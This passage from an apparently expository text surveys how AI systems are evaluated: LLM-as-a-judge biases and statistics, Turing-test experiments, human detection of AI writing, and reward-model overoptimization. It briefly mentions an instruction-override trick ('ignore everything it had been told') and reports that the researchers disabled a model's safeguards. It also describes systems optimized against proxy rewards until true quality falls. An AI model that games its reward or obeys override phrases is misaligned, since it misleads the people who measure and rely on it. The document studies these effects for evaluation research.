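$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. If a person and a model each passed 90% of outputs at random, they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them. If they actually agree on 85%, kappa is 0.03/0.18, or about 0.17, compared with 1 for perfect agreement.

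The method became popular after Zheng and colleagues published *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* in 2023. They found that the verdicts of strong models matched human preferences fairly well, but they also described biases that researchers still struggle with. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026) lists the main ones. A judge may favour an answer because of its position, such as coming first, or because it is longer, even if the extra length adds nothing. It may also favour its own outputs, which is a problem when a company uses its model to compare that model with a rival.

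Position bias is the easiest to deal with. The researcher runs each comparison twice with the order swapped, and counts a tie if the verdict changes. Swapping doesn't reduce length bias, because the longer answer is longer in either position. Researchers can also limit the length of answers, hide which model wrote them, or combine the verdicts of several different judges, but combining verdicts doesn't remove a bias that all the judges share.

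Repeating the judgement isn't enough to show that a model is reliable either. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small models each mark 300 answers three times on a scale from 0 to 100. One gave the same mark all three times for 97% of the answers, and the other did so for 92%. Yet their marks correlated at only 0.28 and 0.34 with the average marks of nine people, who agreed almost perfectly with one another. The more consistent model's marks were on average 23 points higher than people's, while the other model's were about 10 points higher.

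### The alternative annotator test

A researcher who learns that a judge has a correlation of 0.6 with people still doesn't know whether 0.6 is good enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a test with a yes-or-no answer. An annotator is a person who labels data, and the test asks whether using the model is a better choice than recruiting another annotator, once the model's lower cost is taken into account:

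1. At least three people label the same items, usually 50 to 100 of them, and the model labels them too.
2. The researcher leaves out one person. For each item, the researcher checks whether the model's label or that person's label is closer to the labels of everyone else. A tie counts in favour of both.
3. This gives two shares: how often the model did at least as well as the person, and how often the person did at least as well as the model.
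4. The researcher subtracts an allowance, $\varepsilon$, from the person's share because human work costs more. Calderon and colleagues used 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts. The model beats the person if its share is larger than this reduced figure by more than chance would explain.
5. The researcher repeats the comparison for each person. The model passes if it beats at least half of them.

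Suppose Priya, Tom and Lena each watch recordings of 100 attempts at the ball-and-box request and mark each attempt as a success or failure, and a model does the same. We compare the model with Tom by how well each matches Priya's and Lena's labels. They tie on 80 recordings, either because they gave the same label or because Priya and Lena disagreed, so any label matches one of them. On 12 recordings Tom matches Priya and Lena and the model doesn't, and on the other 8 only the model matches them. The model therefore did at least as well as Tom on 88% of recordings, and Tom did at least as well as the model on 92%.

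Tom is 4 points ahead of the model, with a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of about 4.5 points. If Tom, Priya and Lena are crowdworkers, the allowance is 10 points. Tom's lead is 6 points below that, or 1.3 standard errors. Chance could easily produce a gap of that size, so the model doesn't beat Tom. If they are experts, the allowance is 20 points and Tom's lead is 3.6 standard errors below it, so the model beats Tom even though Tom matched Priya and Lena more often. It then passes if it also beats Priya or Lena.

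Passing means a model is good enough for its price, which is a weaker claim than being as accurate as a person. The allowance is also largest when the model is compared with experts, because they cost the most, and researchers tend to hire experts when mistakes matter.

Calderon and colleagues tried six models from 2024 on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with some form of prompt, but the results varied even within a dataset. When describing photographs of skin lesions, every model they tested passed on colour but struggled with shape, such as whether a lesion was symmetrical. When judging chatbot replies to queer teenagers, all the models passed on sensitivity but failed on four of the other nine qualities.

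The test needs the same people to label every item, which is inconvenient when many annotators share the work. *AltRA-Test* (2026) removes this requirement. It draws several human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's label, and checks whether agreement within the group falls. In experiments with real data, models passed in about half of the setups, and the result depended most on the task.

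### When the model agrees with people more than they do

Supporters of LLM judges often compare the rate at which a judge agrees with people to the rate at which people agree with each other. In OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025), which tests models on professional work from 44 occupations, experts compared finished pieces of work without knowing who or what had produced them. The experts agreed with each other about 71% of the time, and the automatic grader agreed with them about 66% of the time. The gap is small, but we can't tell from it whether the grader and the experts make the same kinds of mistakes.

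In a later study the model came out ahead. Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026), in *EuroExec*, had 47 business experts write 413 questions about realistic decisions, such as how to handle a staffing problem under German employment law. Two experts graded each answer from six leading models, which took more than 4,000 hours in total. The researchers then had a seventh model, DeepSeek v4-Pro, do the same grading. They compared rankings with Kendall's rank correlation, which depends on how many pairs two rankings put in the same order:

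| Ranking based on | Two experts | Model and one expert | Model and the experts' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall preference | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| Rubric marks | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Checklist of requirements | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.55 |

If there are no ties, 0.34 means that two experts ordered 67% of pairs the same way, and 0.47 means that the model and an expert did so for about 74%.

Arnal and colleagues warn against concluding that the model represents the average expert better than another expert would. They regard its higher correlation as an artefact of its marks, which exaggerated the differences between the systems. The experts' average rubric marks ranged from 3.04 for the weakest system to 4.14 for the strongest, while the model's ranged from 2.72 to 4.54. Stretching the marks can't by itself raise a rank correlation, which depends only on order. But a judge that marks two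 systems far apart will rarely reverse their order on a single question, whereas experts who mark them close together will often disagree about which is better.

A judge that put the six systems in the same order on every question, without reading the answers, could match the rankings of individual experts quite well if that order was right on average. But it would never find a question on which the best system failed. DeepSeek's model did read the answers, and its average marks put all six systems in the same order as the experts' did. A buyer could have used those marks to find the best system, but would have been misled about how good the weakest was. The experts judged that it met 38% of the checklist requirements, while the model put the figure at 27%.

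### How many human labels a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge can reverse the true ranking when every system it grades is better than the judge. For example, a judge might grade two systems on 100 yes-or-no questions, using its own answers as the key, when only 80 of those answers are right. System A is right on the same 80 questions and 5 more, and system B is right on the same 80 and 15 more. Each system loses a mark when it is right and the judge is wrong, and gains one when both are wrong. A therefore scores 95 and B scores 85, although B answered 10 more questions correctly.

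In practice the damage is usually milder, but high agreement with experts does little to prevent it. Dorner and colleagues mention that the judges in Zheng's original work agreed with experts 85% of the time. At that rate, a system's score could be up to 15 points too high or too low, while the best systems often differ by only a few points. DeepMind's 2020 evaluation model could rank agents despite many errors on single episodes, but those errors might have favoured some agents over others.

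Researchers can correct such a bias with a small number of human labels. Suppose a model judge passes 70% of 100,000 answers. Experts check a random 1,000 of them and pass 65%, while the judge passed 72% of the same 1,000. The judge's pass rate is about 7 points too high, so the corrected estimate is 63%. This estimate is right on average however bad the judge is. But the correction is estimated from only 1,000 expert labels, and more verdicts from the judge can't make it more precise.

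How much the judge helps depends on the correlation $r$ between its verdicts and the experts'. With the best weighting and an unlimited supply of the judge's verdicts, $n$ expert labels are worth

$$\frac{n}{1-r^2}$$

expert labels without a judge. Dorner and colleagues proved that if the judge is no more accurate than the system it evaluates, $r^2$ can't exceed one half. The judge can then at most double the value of the expert labels.

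To see why, suppose a system succeeds on 90% of its answers, so that about 100 of the 1,000 answers the experts check are failures. A judge that is also right 90% of the time makes about 100 mistakes, as many as there are failures. In the best case, all its mistakes are false alarms, so it catches every failure but flags 200 answers, only half of which are failures. This gives an $r^2$ of 0.44, so the 1,000 expert labels are worth 1,800. If the judge instead catches 50 failures and raises 50 false alarms, $r^2$ falls to 0.20 and the labels are worth about 1,250. They are worth close to 2,000 only when both the system and the judge are nearly perfect.

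A team that needs the precision of 1,000 expert labels must therefore still collect at least 500, even with millions of free verdicts from the judge. Dorner and colleagues rarely found larger reductions in their experiments, and only when the best available models judged much weaker ones.

The limit applies equally to crowdworkers who stand in for experts. It doesn't apply when judging is easier than doing the task, as with DeepMind's towers, because the judge can then be more accurate than the system. It matters most for the newest and strongest systems, since there may be no better model to judge them.

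### Keeping people for a sample

Researchers usually have people rate a sample of items to validate a model judge, then discard those ratings and rely on the model alone. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) proposes a two-stage design that keeps the human ratings. The model rates every item, people rate a random sample, and the final estimate uses the human ratings to correct the model's. Because the researcher sets each item's chance of being rated by a person, the estimate remains valid even if the model predicts human ratings badly, though it is less precise.

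Suppose a study without a model would need $n^*$ human ratings. If the model rates $N$ items and people also rate a share $\pi$ of them, Kim's formula for reaching the same precision can be written as

$$\frac{N}{n^*} = 1 + \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\,(1-R^2),$$

where $R^2$ is the squared correlation between the human ratings and the model's predictions of them. For a target of 200 and an $R^2$ of 0.7, a study in which the model rates 400 items needs about 93 human ratings. If the model rates 2,000 items, 65 are enough. However many items the model rates, the number never falls below $n^*(1-R^2)$, which is 60 here. The limit found by Dorner and colleagues follows from the same arithmetic, since a target of 1,000 and an $R^2$ of 0.5 give a minimum of 500.

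The share of items that people rate can vary with how well the model predicts each kind. Kim cites an earlier study of empathy in conversation, where agreement between experts and models ranged from a kappa of 0.17 to 0.86 depending on the quality being judged. Suppose a study has 500 items of a kind that the model predicts well ($R^2$ = 0.8) and 500 that it predicts poorly ($R^2$ = 0.3). To match the precision of 200 human ratings, the most efficient plan sends 33 of the first kind and 61 of the second to people. A plan that concentrates on the first kind, with 150 and 45, needs about twice as many human ratings for the same precision. The saving over using one rate for everything is modest. It was 12.9% in Kim's most favourable comparison and only about 2% when the model predicted both kinds moderately well.

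*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) takes a related approach and builds the judge's rates of false passes and correct passes into the estimate. Both methods estimate averages over many items, so neither can correct the verdict on a particular answer. Kim also assumes that the human ratings are the right standard, which several other studies question.

### Which people, and which answers?

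Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one model judge with two groups of people. Three experts and five crowdworkers had marked the same 1,600 summaries of news articles for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. Across these four qualities, the judge's marks correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' average, but at only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers'. Whether a researcher would have called the judge fairly good or useless therefore depended on which group they had hired.

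Each crowdworker's marks had a correlation of over 0.6 with the average of the others, so the crowdworkers weren't answering at random. The experts' average predicted the crowdworkers' marks no better than the judge model did. Replacing a very small judge model with one 64 times larger raised the average correlation with the experts from 0.13 to 0.55, but barely changed the correlation with the crowdworkers.

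The two groups seem to have been measuring different things. The experts' marks depended partly on which program wrote the summary, while the crowdworkers' marks depended on the article and hardly at all on the program. That makes the crowdworkers a poor choice for ranking programs, but it doesn't prove that the experts were right. The experts had also seen one another's first marks before giving their final ones, which probably brought their marks closer together. Checking reliability wouldn't have revealed the problem, since both groups were reliable.

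Judges can also agree on quality but disagree about which cases are difficult. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, used the same summaries and 17 models. They fitted a statistical model, related to the item response model described earlier, that predicts each mark from the summary's quality, the rater's strictness and the aspect of quality being marked. They counted a case as hard to judge if the actual marks were still far from the predictions.

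People's and models' estimates of quality had a rank correlation of 0.37, but for difficulty the correlation was only 0.09. When Cong and colleagues used only the experts and the seven larger models, the correlation for quality rose to 0.69, while the one for difficulty stayed at 0.09. Models had particular trouble judging consistency, which requires checking the summary's facts against the article, while people had more trouble with coherence. So a developer who sends people the cases on which several models disagree won't necessarily be sending the ones where people can help most. Cases that are easy for people and hard for models are better candidates, and Cong and colleagues could partly predict these from features of the text.

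Some items have more than one defensible rating. Suppose 100 raters must choose one name for the colour of a toy that is between pink and white. All of them would accept either name, but 60 pick pink. Now suppose they must say whether a joke is insulting, and 60 accept only "yes" while 40 accept only "no". Both items produce the same 60–40 split, so the labels alone can't distinguish them. A model that gives the minority answer has made no mistake about the toy, but most raters would reject its answer about the joke. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) compares this forced choice with letting raters mark every answer they consider acceptable, which would distinguish the two cases.

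Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLJ Cards* that matching reference scores covers only one aspect of validity. They ask researchers who use LLM judges to report what their criteria miss, whose values they reflect, and what harm a wrong score could do.

### A judge that takes part

All these judges grade finished outputs, so they can't replace a person who tests a system by interacting with it. The closest attempt to automate that job is *Online Agent-as-a-Judge*, from the games company KRAFTON. Its judge plays a member of a simulated family and creates the situations it needs for its tests. For example, to test whether a character keeps its word, the judge can ask it to fetch a coffee and watch whether it goes to get one.

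A judge like this could easily spoil the test by giving away the answer. To test how a parent handles danger, it is allowed to say that a child is reaching for a kitchen knife, but not that knives are dangerous. A separate model checks each planned remark and rejects any that would reveal the desired response.

The researchers used 32 criteria written by people, such as whether a character makes up after a quarrel. They compared the new judge with one that read a record of ordinary play and one that could also search the record. All three used the same underlying model and the same rules for reaching a verdict:

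| Result | Reads the record | Searches the record | Takes part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough evidence for a pass or fail | 56% | 54% | 92% |
| Verdict matched the human label | 33% | 40% | 70% |
| The same, for conflicts | 17% | 17% | 96% |
| The same, for memory | 0% | 14% | 33% |

Taking part helped the judge most with conflicts, because insults and broken promises seldom happened in ordinary play. Removing live interaction made much less difference in DeepMind's experiments, where every recorded episode already contained a request for the agent to respond to. A judge seems to need interaction less when the behaviour being judged would often happen anyway.

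The validation was limited. The judge that took part agreed with people on 93 of the 114 cases they had labelled as passes, but on only 87 of the 144 they had labelled as failures, so a developer who relied on it would have missed about four failures in ten. The paper doesn't report how many people supplied the labels or how often they agreed, so it is hard to know whether the judge's overall agreement of 70% is close to what another person would achieve. The comparison also counted "insufficient evidence" as a mismatch, so the other two judges' low scores partly reflect missing evidence rather than poor judgement.

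People also decided what to test. The judge's notes included observations outside the 32 criteria, such as a character asking the same question after every action, and designers used these notes to write new criteria. This is part of what a good human tester does, but the designers still chose which observations mattered.

### Has the judge replaced people?

A model validated only by its agreement with human judges can take over much of their work, but people still set the standard. Calderon and colleagues proved that the ideal judge in their test always gives the majority's label or, for numerical scores, the average. Such a judge can do better than any single annotator, but it can't show that the majority was wrong.

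Suppose a model disagreed with most dermatologists about which skin lesions were cancerous, and biopsies later proved the model right. In a test based on the dermatologists' labels, the model would lose marks on the cases it got right and they got wrong. Biopsies can reveal this because they don't depend on anyone's opinion of the photograph, but there is no such outside check for the ball and the box.

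Agreement is also evidence only about outputs like those people have labelled. A judge validated on last year's chatbots may not agree with people about a new one that writes differently or does new kinds of work, and the only way to find out is to collect more human labels. Kim's design includes this step in every study. A team that validates its judge once and then dismisses its annotators is assuming the agreement will last.

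## How reliable are human judges?

A model judge validated against people repeats any mistakes those people share. Such mistakes are easiest to find when the question has a known answer, so much of the clearest evidence about human judges comes from experiments in which they judge whether they are dealing with a person or a machine.

In the early 1900s, crowds in Berlin watched a horse called Clever Hans answer arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that the horse usually failed if the questioner didn't know the answer or stood out of sight. Without realising it, questioners leaned forward slightly to watch the tapping and straightened up when it reached the right number, and the horse had learned to stop at that movement. Someone who keeps rephrasing a question until a chatbot gives a sensible reply may also be supplying the answer without realising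 it.

ELIZA's users made a different mistake. They read understanding into replies that contained almost none, even though the program picked up no hidden signals from them. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote ELIZA, recalled that his secretary had watched him work on it for months, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room.

Neither case tells us how people do when they are trying to catch a machine out, as the interrogator in Turing's game is.

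### The game with modern players

Jones and Bergen ran that game with language models in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026). They recruited 126 psychology students from the University of California San Diego and 158 workers from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the hidden human. The interrogator saw two conversations side by side, one with a person and one with a machine, and had up to five minutes to decide which was which. Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages each.

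The machines were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, and a version of ELIZA. ELIZA served as a check on the interrogators. If they couldn't identify even ELIZA as a machine, a score of 50% for a language model might only mean that they were guessing.

A language model also needs instructions, and Jones and Bergen wrote two sets. The short set told the model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human, and added some background, such as recent news. The persona set also told it to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Interrogators picked each system as the human this often:

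| System | Students | Prolific workers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1, short instructions | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, short instructions | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, short instructions | 17% | 25% | 21% |

A machine that nobody could distinguish from a person would score 50%, so both models with a persona passed. Some writers take an easier pass mark of 30% from Turing's prediction. GPT-4.5 reaches that mark overall even without the persona, and ELIZA misses it by less than three points among Prolific workers.

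Interrogators mistook GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. This is an odd result for a test of whether people can tell the two apart, because the interrogators would have been right 73% of the time if they had reversed every verdict. They were evidently responding to some real difference between GPT-4.5 and people, but they usually drew the wrong conclusion from it.

Five minutes is short, so Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 205 Prolific workers, who had to use a full fifteen minutes and exchanged nearly three times as many messages. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn by then. Interrogators picked GPT-5 as the human 59% of the time, LLaMa 56% and ELIZA 17%, so both language models passed again. The extra time may have helped the interrogators, because LLaMa and ELIZA each scored about ten points lower than they had with Prolific workers in the five-minute games,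 though neither drop is large enough to rule out chance.

### What the interrogators were judging

Turing imagined an interrogator who sets chess problems and sums, but only 12% of interrogations in the five-minute games tested knowledge or reasoning. Small talk came up in 61%, and half included questions about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. Interrogators most often based their verdicts on the player's writing style, including typing errors, and on how the conversation flowed, though others wrote that they could "just tell".

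Asking about human experiences, such as falling in love, was one of the least effective approaches, perhaps because models are trained on so much writing about them. Interrogators were more accurate when they judged by how a player handled questions, or decided that a player was human because it lacked knowledge any AI would have. Many people judged ELIZA to be human because they thought an AI wouldn't be so rude or sarcastic, which had little to do with the mistake Weizenbaum's users made.

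The persona instructions doubled GPT-4.5's score without changing its knowledge or ability to reason. If interrogators had been judging which player was more intelligent, playing a shy teenager should have made little difference and might even have lowered the score. The scores at the bottom of the table are even harder to read as measures of intelligence. Interrogators picked GPT-4o and ELIZA as the human about equally often, although only GPT-4o can write a computer program or explain a contract.

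Jones and Bergen conclude that interrogators judge each player against their own ideas of how people and AI systems behave. A machine can match those ideas better than a real person does, and the ideas will change as people get used to chatbots. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says of the Turing test, "increasingly, it's measuring humanlikeness".

The result is fair even with the persona, because every program needs instructions of some kind, and to pass, the model had to seem more human than an actual person in half of its games. But nobody coached the human participants, and Jones and Bergen accept that these people might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they too had been told to act like introverted nineteen-year-olds. The game also showed one limit of the models. When told only to seem human, they couldn't work out how to do it well. Bergen distinguishes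 working this out from being able to seem human once somebody has explained how.

Whether something is human and whether it is intelligent are different questions, and a verdict on one is weak evidence about the other. According to CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), a recent article in *Science* criticises the continued confusion of the two. Researchers largely abandoned the Turing test as a formal benchmark years ago, but its focus on humanlike intelligence still influences how people discuss artificial general intelligence.

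### Six tasks and 72,191 verdicts

The largest comparison of human and machine judges comes from Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026), in *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*. An earlier version had the title *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*. The researchers collected 36,499 answers from 636 people and 37 AI systems on six tasks:

- writing a caption for an image
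- giving the first word that another word brings to mind
- holding a conversation
- naming the main colour of an image
- naming three things in an image
- looking around an image, which produces a record of eye movements

In the main experiments, 1,916 human judges saw one answer or one finished conversation at a time and said whether it came from a person or a machine. The researchers also built ten AI judges. Most were simple classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples where to draw the line between two groups. The scores below are balanced accuracy, so guessing earns 50%:

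| Task | Human judges | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Captions | 57% | 78% |
| Word association | 53% | Better than people |
| Conversation | 57% | 66% |
| Main colour | 58% | Worse than people |
| Naming things | 58% | 81% |
| Eye movements | 57% | 80% |

The classifiers did this with very little information. The caption classifier worked without the images, and the conversation classifier worked from single sentences, while people read the whole exchange. The classifiers also used different evidence than people did. Of the chatbots in the conversation task, an older one, Blenderbot, was the hardest for people to detect and the easiest for the classifier. When Blenderbot talked to another AI, people labelled it human 67% of the time, slightly more often than they recognised two humans talking to each other.

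The comparison is unfair in one respect, because the classifiers had studied thousands of labelled answers and most of the people had studied none. So Zhang and colleagues gave some people practice with feedback and retrained the classifiers on equally few examples. People then did better than the classifiers on captions and colours, and about as well on conversations, but the classifiers kept their lead on the other three tasks. Training therefore explains only part of the classifiers' advantage.

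The classifiers' success doesn't show that AI in general is better than people at recognising AI. When tested on an AI system they hadn't been trained on, the classifiers still beat people on captions and word association, but did slightly worse than people on conversations. ChatGPT, given no examples, beat people on all three visual tasks, but lost to them by nearly ten points on captions and did poorly on conversations. Agarwal (2026), in *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human*, reports that, more recently, seven chatbots identified just three AI participants across 98 tests.

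Zhang and colleagues also report that a system's ability to imitate people had almost no correlation with ordinary measures of its performance. Their evidence comes from the caption task, where standard scores measure how closely a caption resembles those that people wrote. A captioning system called GIT scored higher than one called BLIP, but BLIP was better at passing for a person. A correct answer can make a machine seem less human. If most people mistake the dog in a photograph for a wolf, for example, a machine that answers "dog" is easier to tell from a person than one that answers "wolf".

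### Readers who know what to look for

So far people have done little better than guess, but most were members of the public with no special experience. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) found readers who did far better. They showed people 300 non-fiction articles in five batches of 60. Half came from American newspapers and magazines, and a language model wrote the other half from the same headlines.

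Four readers who didn't use language models for writing labelled 57% of the AI articles in the first batch as AI, but also 52% of the human ones. Their accuracy was close to chance, yet they rated their confidence at about 4 out of 5. Five readers who often used the models for work such as editing and copywriting identified 93% of the AI articles and mislabelled about 4% of the human ones. Nobody had trained them or told them which answers were right.

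The inexperienced readers were suspicious of any unusual word or neutral tone, and expected people to write more correctly than machines. The experienced readers knew which words the models overuse, and that people make more grammatical mistakes than machines do. They also noticed subtler signs, such as quotations from several experts who all talk the same way.

For the last batch, the researchers collected the experienced readers' own lists of clues and told a model to avoid them when writing its articles. One reader missed every AI article. The other four each caught at least 87% of them, and the majority vote of the five was right on all 60 articles in the batch. Over the whole experiment, the majority was wrong about one of 300 articles. Only one automatic detector, a commercial product called Pangram, did about as well. GPT-4o, given the same clues, caught one of the 30 disguised articles.

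Five readers are a small sample, and Russell and colleagues chose them deliberately. However, after finding one excellent reader, they recruited the other four for their similar experience, not for past success at the task, and all four were also good at recognising AI-written articles. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation. The AI-written articles came from 2024 models, and text from newer models may be harder to recognise.

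Other studies found weaker effects of experience. Zhang and colleagues recruited 33 AI experts, who were better than other judges at recognising machine answers but no better at recognising human ones. In Jones and Bergen's games, neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots consistently made interrogators more accurate. One likely reason is that chatting with a model prepares judges less well than editing its prose for a living. The material also differed, and an article of several hundred words contains many more clues than a few messages in teenage slang.

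Recognising machine-written text and judging its quality are different skills. Experience may matter just as much for judging quality, but this is hard to prove because there is usually no record of the right answer, as with the news summaries that Narayanan's experts and crowdworkers marked differently. Experience could even make readers less fair. Someone who spots phrases typical of machine writing in the first paragraph may mark down the rest of the article because a machine wrote it.

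### Disagreeing with the author

In the experiments in *A moral Turing test*, participants read justifications for moral and non-moral choices, some written by people and some by language models. They guessed whether a person or a model had written each one and said whether they agreed with it. Their guesses were better than chance but less than 75% accurate.

Overall, participants agreed with the human justifications no more than with the machine ones, and in the hardest moral cases they preferred the machine's. But they were less likely to agree with a justification if they believed an AI had written it, whether or not they were right. They also tended to reject arguments that weighed harms against benefits, for example by counting the lives an action would save. The researchers suggest that people may expect an AI to argue like that.

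These beliefs were the participants' own guesses, so people may have disliked a justification because they thought a machine had written it, or assumed a machine had written it because they disliked it. A cleaner test would show the same text to two randomly chosen groups and tell one that a person wrote it and the other that an AI did.

If judges favour answers they think a person wrote, hiding the authors' names reduces the bias but doesn't remove it, because judges can sometimes guess who wrote each answer. Suppose a judge compares two equally good answers, one by a person and one by a model, and picks the one they think is human 60% of the time. With names attached, the human answer wins 60% of comparisons. Without names, a judge who guesses the author correctly 70% of the time will pick the human answer in 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 40% = 54% of comparisons, which can be enough to decide a contest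 between a model and a professional.

Judges can disagree without being biased. Philosophers have argued for centuries about whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, and two people who answer differently may both have thought carefully. But a judge who accepts a justification from a person and rejects the same words from a machine is making an error, because the argument is the same. Researchers can look for such errors without settling the moral question, by changing something irrelevant and seeing whether the verdict changes. They test LLM judges for position bias in the same way, by swapping the order of two answers.

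### Getting better verdicts from people

Defenders of human judgement can fairly say that most of these experiments tested it under poor conditions, for example by using bored students who had five minutes and nothing to gain from being right. Jones and Bergen themselves suggest trying games of an hour or more, rewards for accuracy, and practice with feedback.

Harder questioning seems to help. In these games, the most accurate interrogators were those who typed nonsense or tried a standard trick for overriding a model's instructions, such as telling it to ignore everything it had been told. Few people did either, and those who did may have been more skilled to begin with.

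Zhang and colleagues tested live questioning more directly, with a phone app that let a judge put the same questions to a hidden person and GPT-3.5. Judges who read finished conversations scored 57%, but the live judges were right every time, even when the hidden person was pretending to be a machine. The live judges could compare the two players and ask whatever they liked, whereas the speakers in the finished conversations weren't trying to expose each other. These differences may explain why live contact mattered more here than in DeepMind's Playroom.

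However, the perfect score was partly due to giveaways. GPT-3.5 sometimes refused a question by saying it was an AI, and its replies differed slightly in speed and length from those of a person typing on a phone. In a follow-up, 28 people played 188 games with a LLaMa model after the researchers switched off its safeguards. The judges made some mistakes this time, but were more accurate in longer conversations.

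In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, a short round of judging practice with feedback produced only small improvements, which could have been due to chance. Russell's best readers had learned from long experience with AI writing. A company that needs good judges may therefore do better to look for people who already have the right experience than to train whoever is available.

Adding judges helps only if most of them would be right on their own. If five independent judges each pick the person over ELIZA 77% of the time, as interrogators did on average, their majority will be right about 92% of the time. But if each of them picks GPT-4.5 over the person 73% of the time, the majority will be wrong about 87% of the time. Russell's panel worked so well because its members were good individually and looked for different things. One knew that models like to call invented people Emily or Sarah,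 and another concentrated on whether quotations sounded natural, so disguised text that fooled one of them didn't fool the rest.

### What is left of the three claims

These experiments most weaken the claim that people are the best instrument available. An untrained person working alone is bad at telling whether a text or an answer came from a machine, and in several tasks a simple classifier does better. A panel of experienced readers can match the best detectors, so the claim may still hold for some people and some tasks, but its defenders have to say which. They can also point out that detection is only one use of human judgement. None of the experiments measured how well people judge whether behaviour is sensible or helpful, and the classifiers that beat them can't judge that at all.

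The evidence hardly affects the claim that only a judge of roughly human ability can detect intelligence in open-ended behaviour. The eye-movement classifier worked from the first ten places a viewer looked at. It didn't need to understand the picture, because it was only sorting people from machines. The results do show that human ability isn't enough to make someone a good judge, but that is consistent with the claim.

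Supporters of the boldest claim, that human response is part of what intelligence is, can dismiss most of these errors because their claim concerns suitable observers in suitable conditions. That is harder for Proudfoot, whose criterion requires an average interrogator and a game with no limits on its subject. Jones and Bergen's experiment nearly met both requirements, and GPT-4.5 did better than the people it played against. Proudfoot could accept that GPT-4.5 is intelligent, as many people would. But the instructions that made it succeed were about shyness and slang, which seem to have little to do with whether a machine can think.

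A supporter could keep human judgement as the test but replace the imitation game by asking people directly which player seems more intelligent. The answers would probably be quite different. Jones and Bergen's interrogators sometimes took a player's ignorance as a sign that it was human, and few people would take it as a sign of intelligence.

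## Do scores still track human judgement once systems are built to raise them?

A change of instructions doubled GPT-4.5's score in Jones and Bergen's experiment, and developers often put far more effort into raising a score. They train a system against a reward model, try dozens of versions on a public leaderboard, or train it on problems like those in a benchmark. A score that agreed with human judgement before this work may no longer do so.

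Suppose a reward model learns from people's choices between ordinary chatbot answers of 50 to 300 words. Longer answers in that range are usually better because they contain more of what people need, so the model scores them higher and agrees with people on most pairs of these answers. Its developers then have the chatbot write 1,000 answers to each question and keep the one with the highest score. The chosen answer is 900 words long and repeats itself, and people like it less than a typical answer. The reward model has not changed, but the developers tested it on ordinary answers, and picking the highest score out of 1,000 tends to select unusual ones.

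This is an example of Goodhart's law, usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". That is a little too strong, since aiming at an imperfect measure often helps for a while.

### How far can a reward model be pushed?

The best-known measurements of the effect are in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained much smaller proxy reward models on the results. Finally, they made a language model's answers score higher and higher on a proxy and recorded how the gold score changed.

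They did this in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-$n$ sampling, has the language model write $n$ answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. To measure how far either method had moved the system from its starting point, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D = \text{average of } \ln\frac{P_{\text{new}}(\text{answer})}{P_{\text{old}}(\text{answer})},$$

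where the average is over the new system's answers. It is zero if nothing has changed, and grows as the system gives more answers that the old one would rarely have given. For best-of-$n$ sampling it depends only on $n$, and equals $\ln n - (n-1)/n$. Writing $d$ for the square root of $D$, Gao and colleagues found that the gold score under best-of-$n$ followed the curve

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d).$$

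Here $\alpha$ sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the proxy's errors pull it down later. The curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. With the invented values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.3$, it gives these scores, where zero is the average for the original system:

| Answers to choose from | Distance $d$ | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.76 |
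| 43 | 1.67 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.66 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.16 |

The proxy score rises all the way down the table because adding more answers can only raise the best score. A team that watched only the proxy would pick from 60,000 answers and lose most of the gain available from picking from 43. Gao and colleagues chose the form of the curve using data up to 1,000 answers, and it then held up in an experiment with 60,000. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall, with $\log d$ replacing the second $d$ in the formula.

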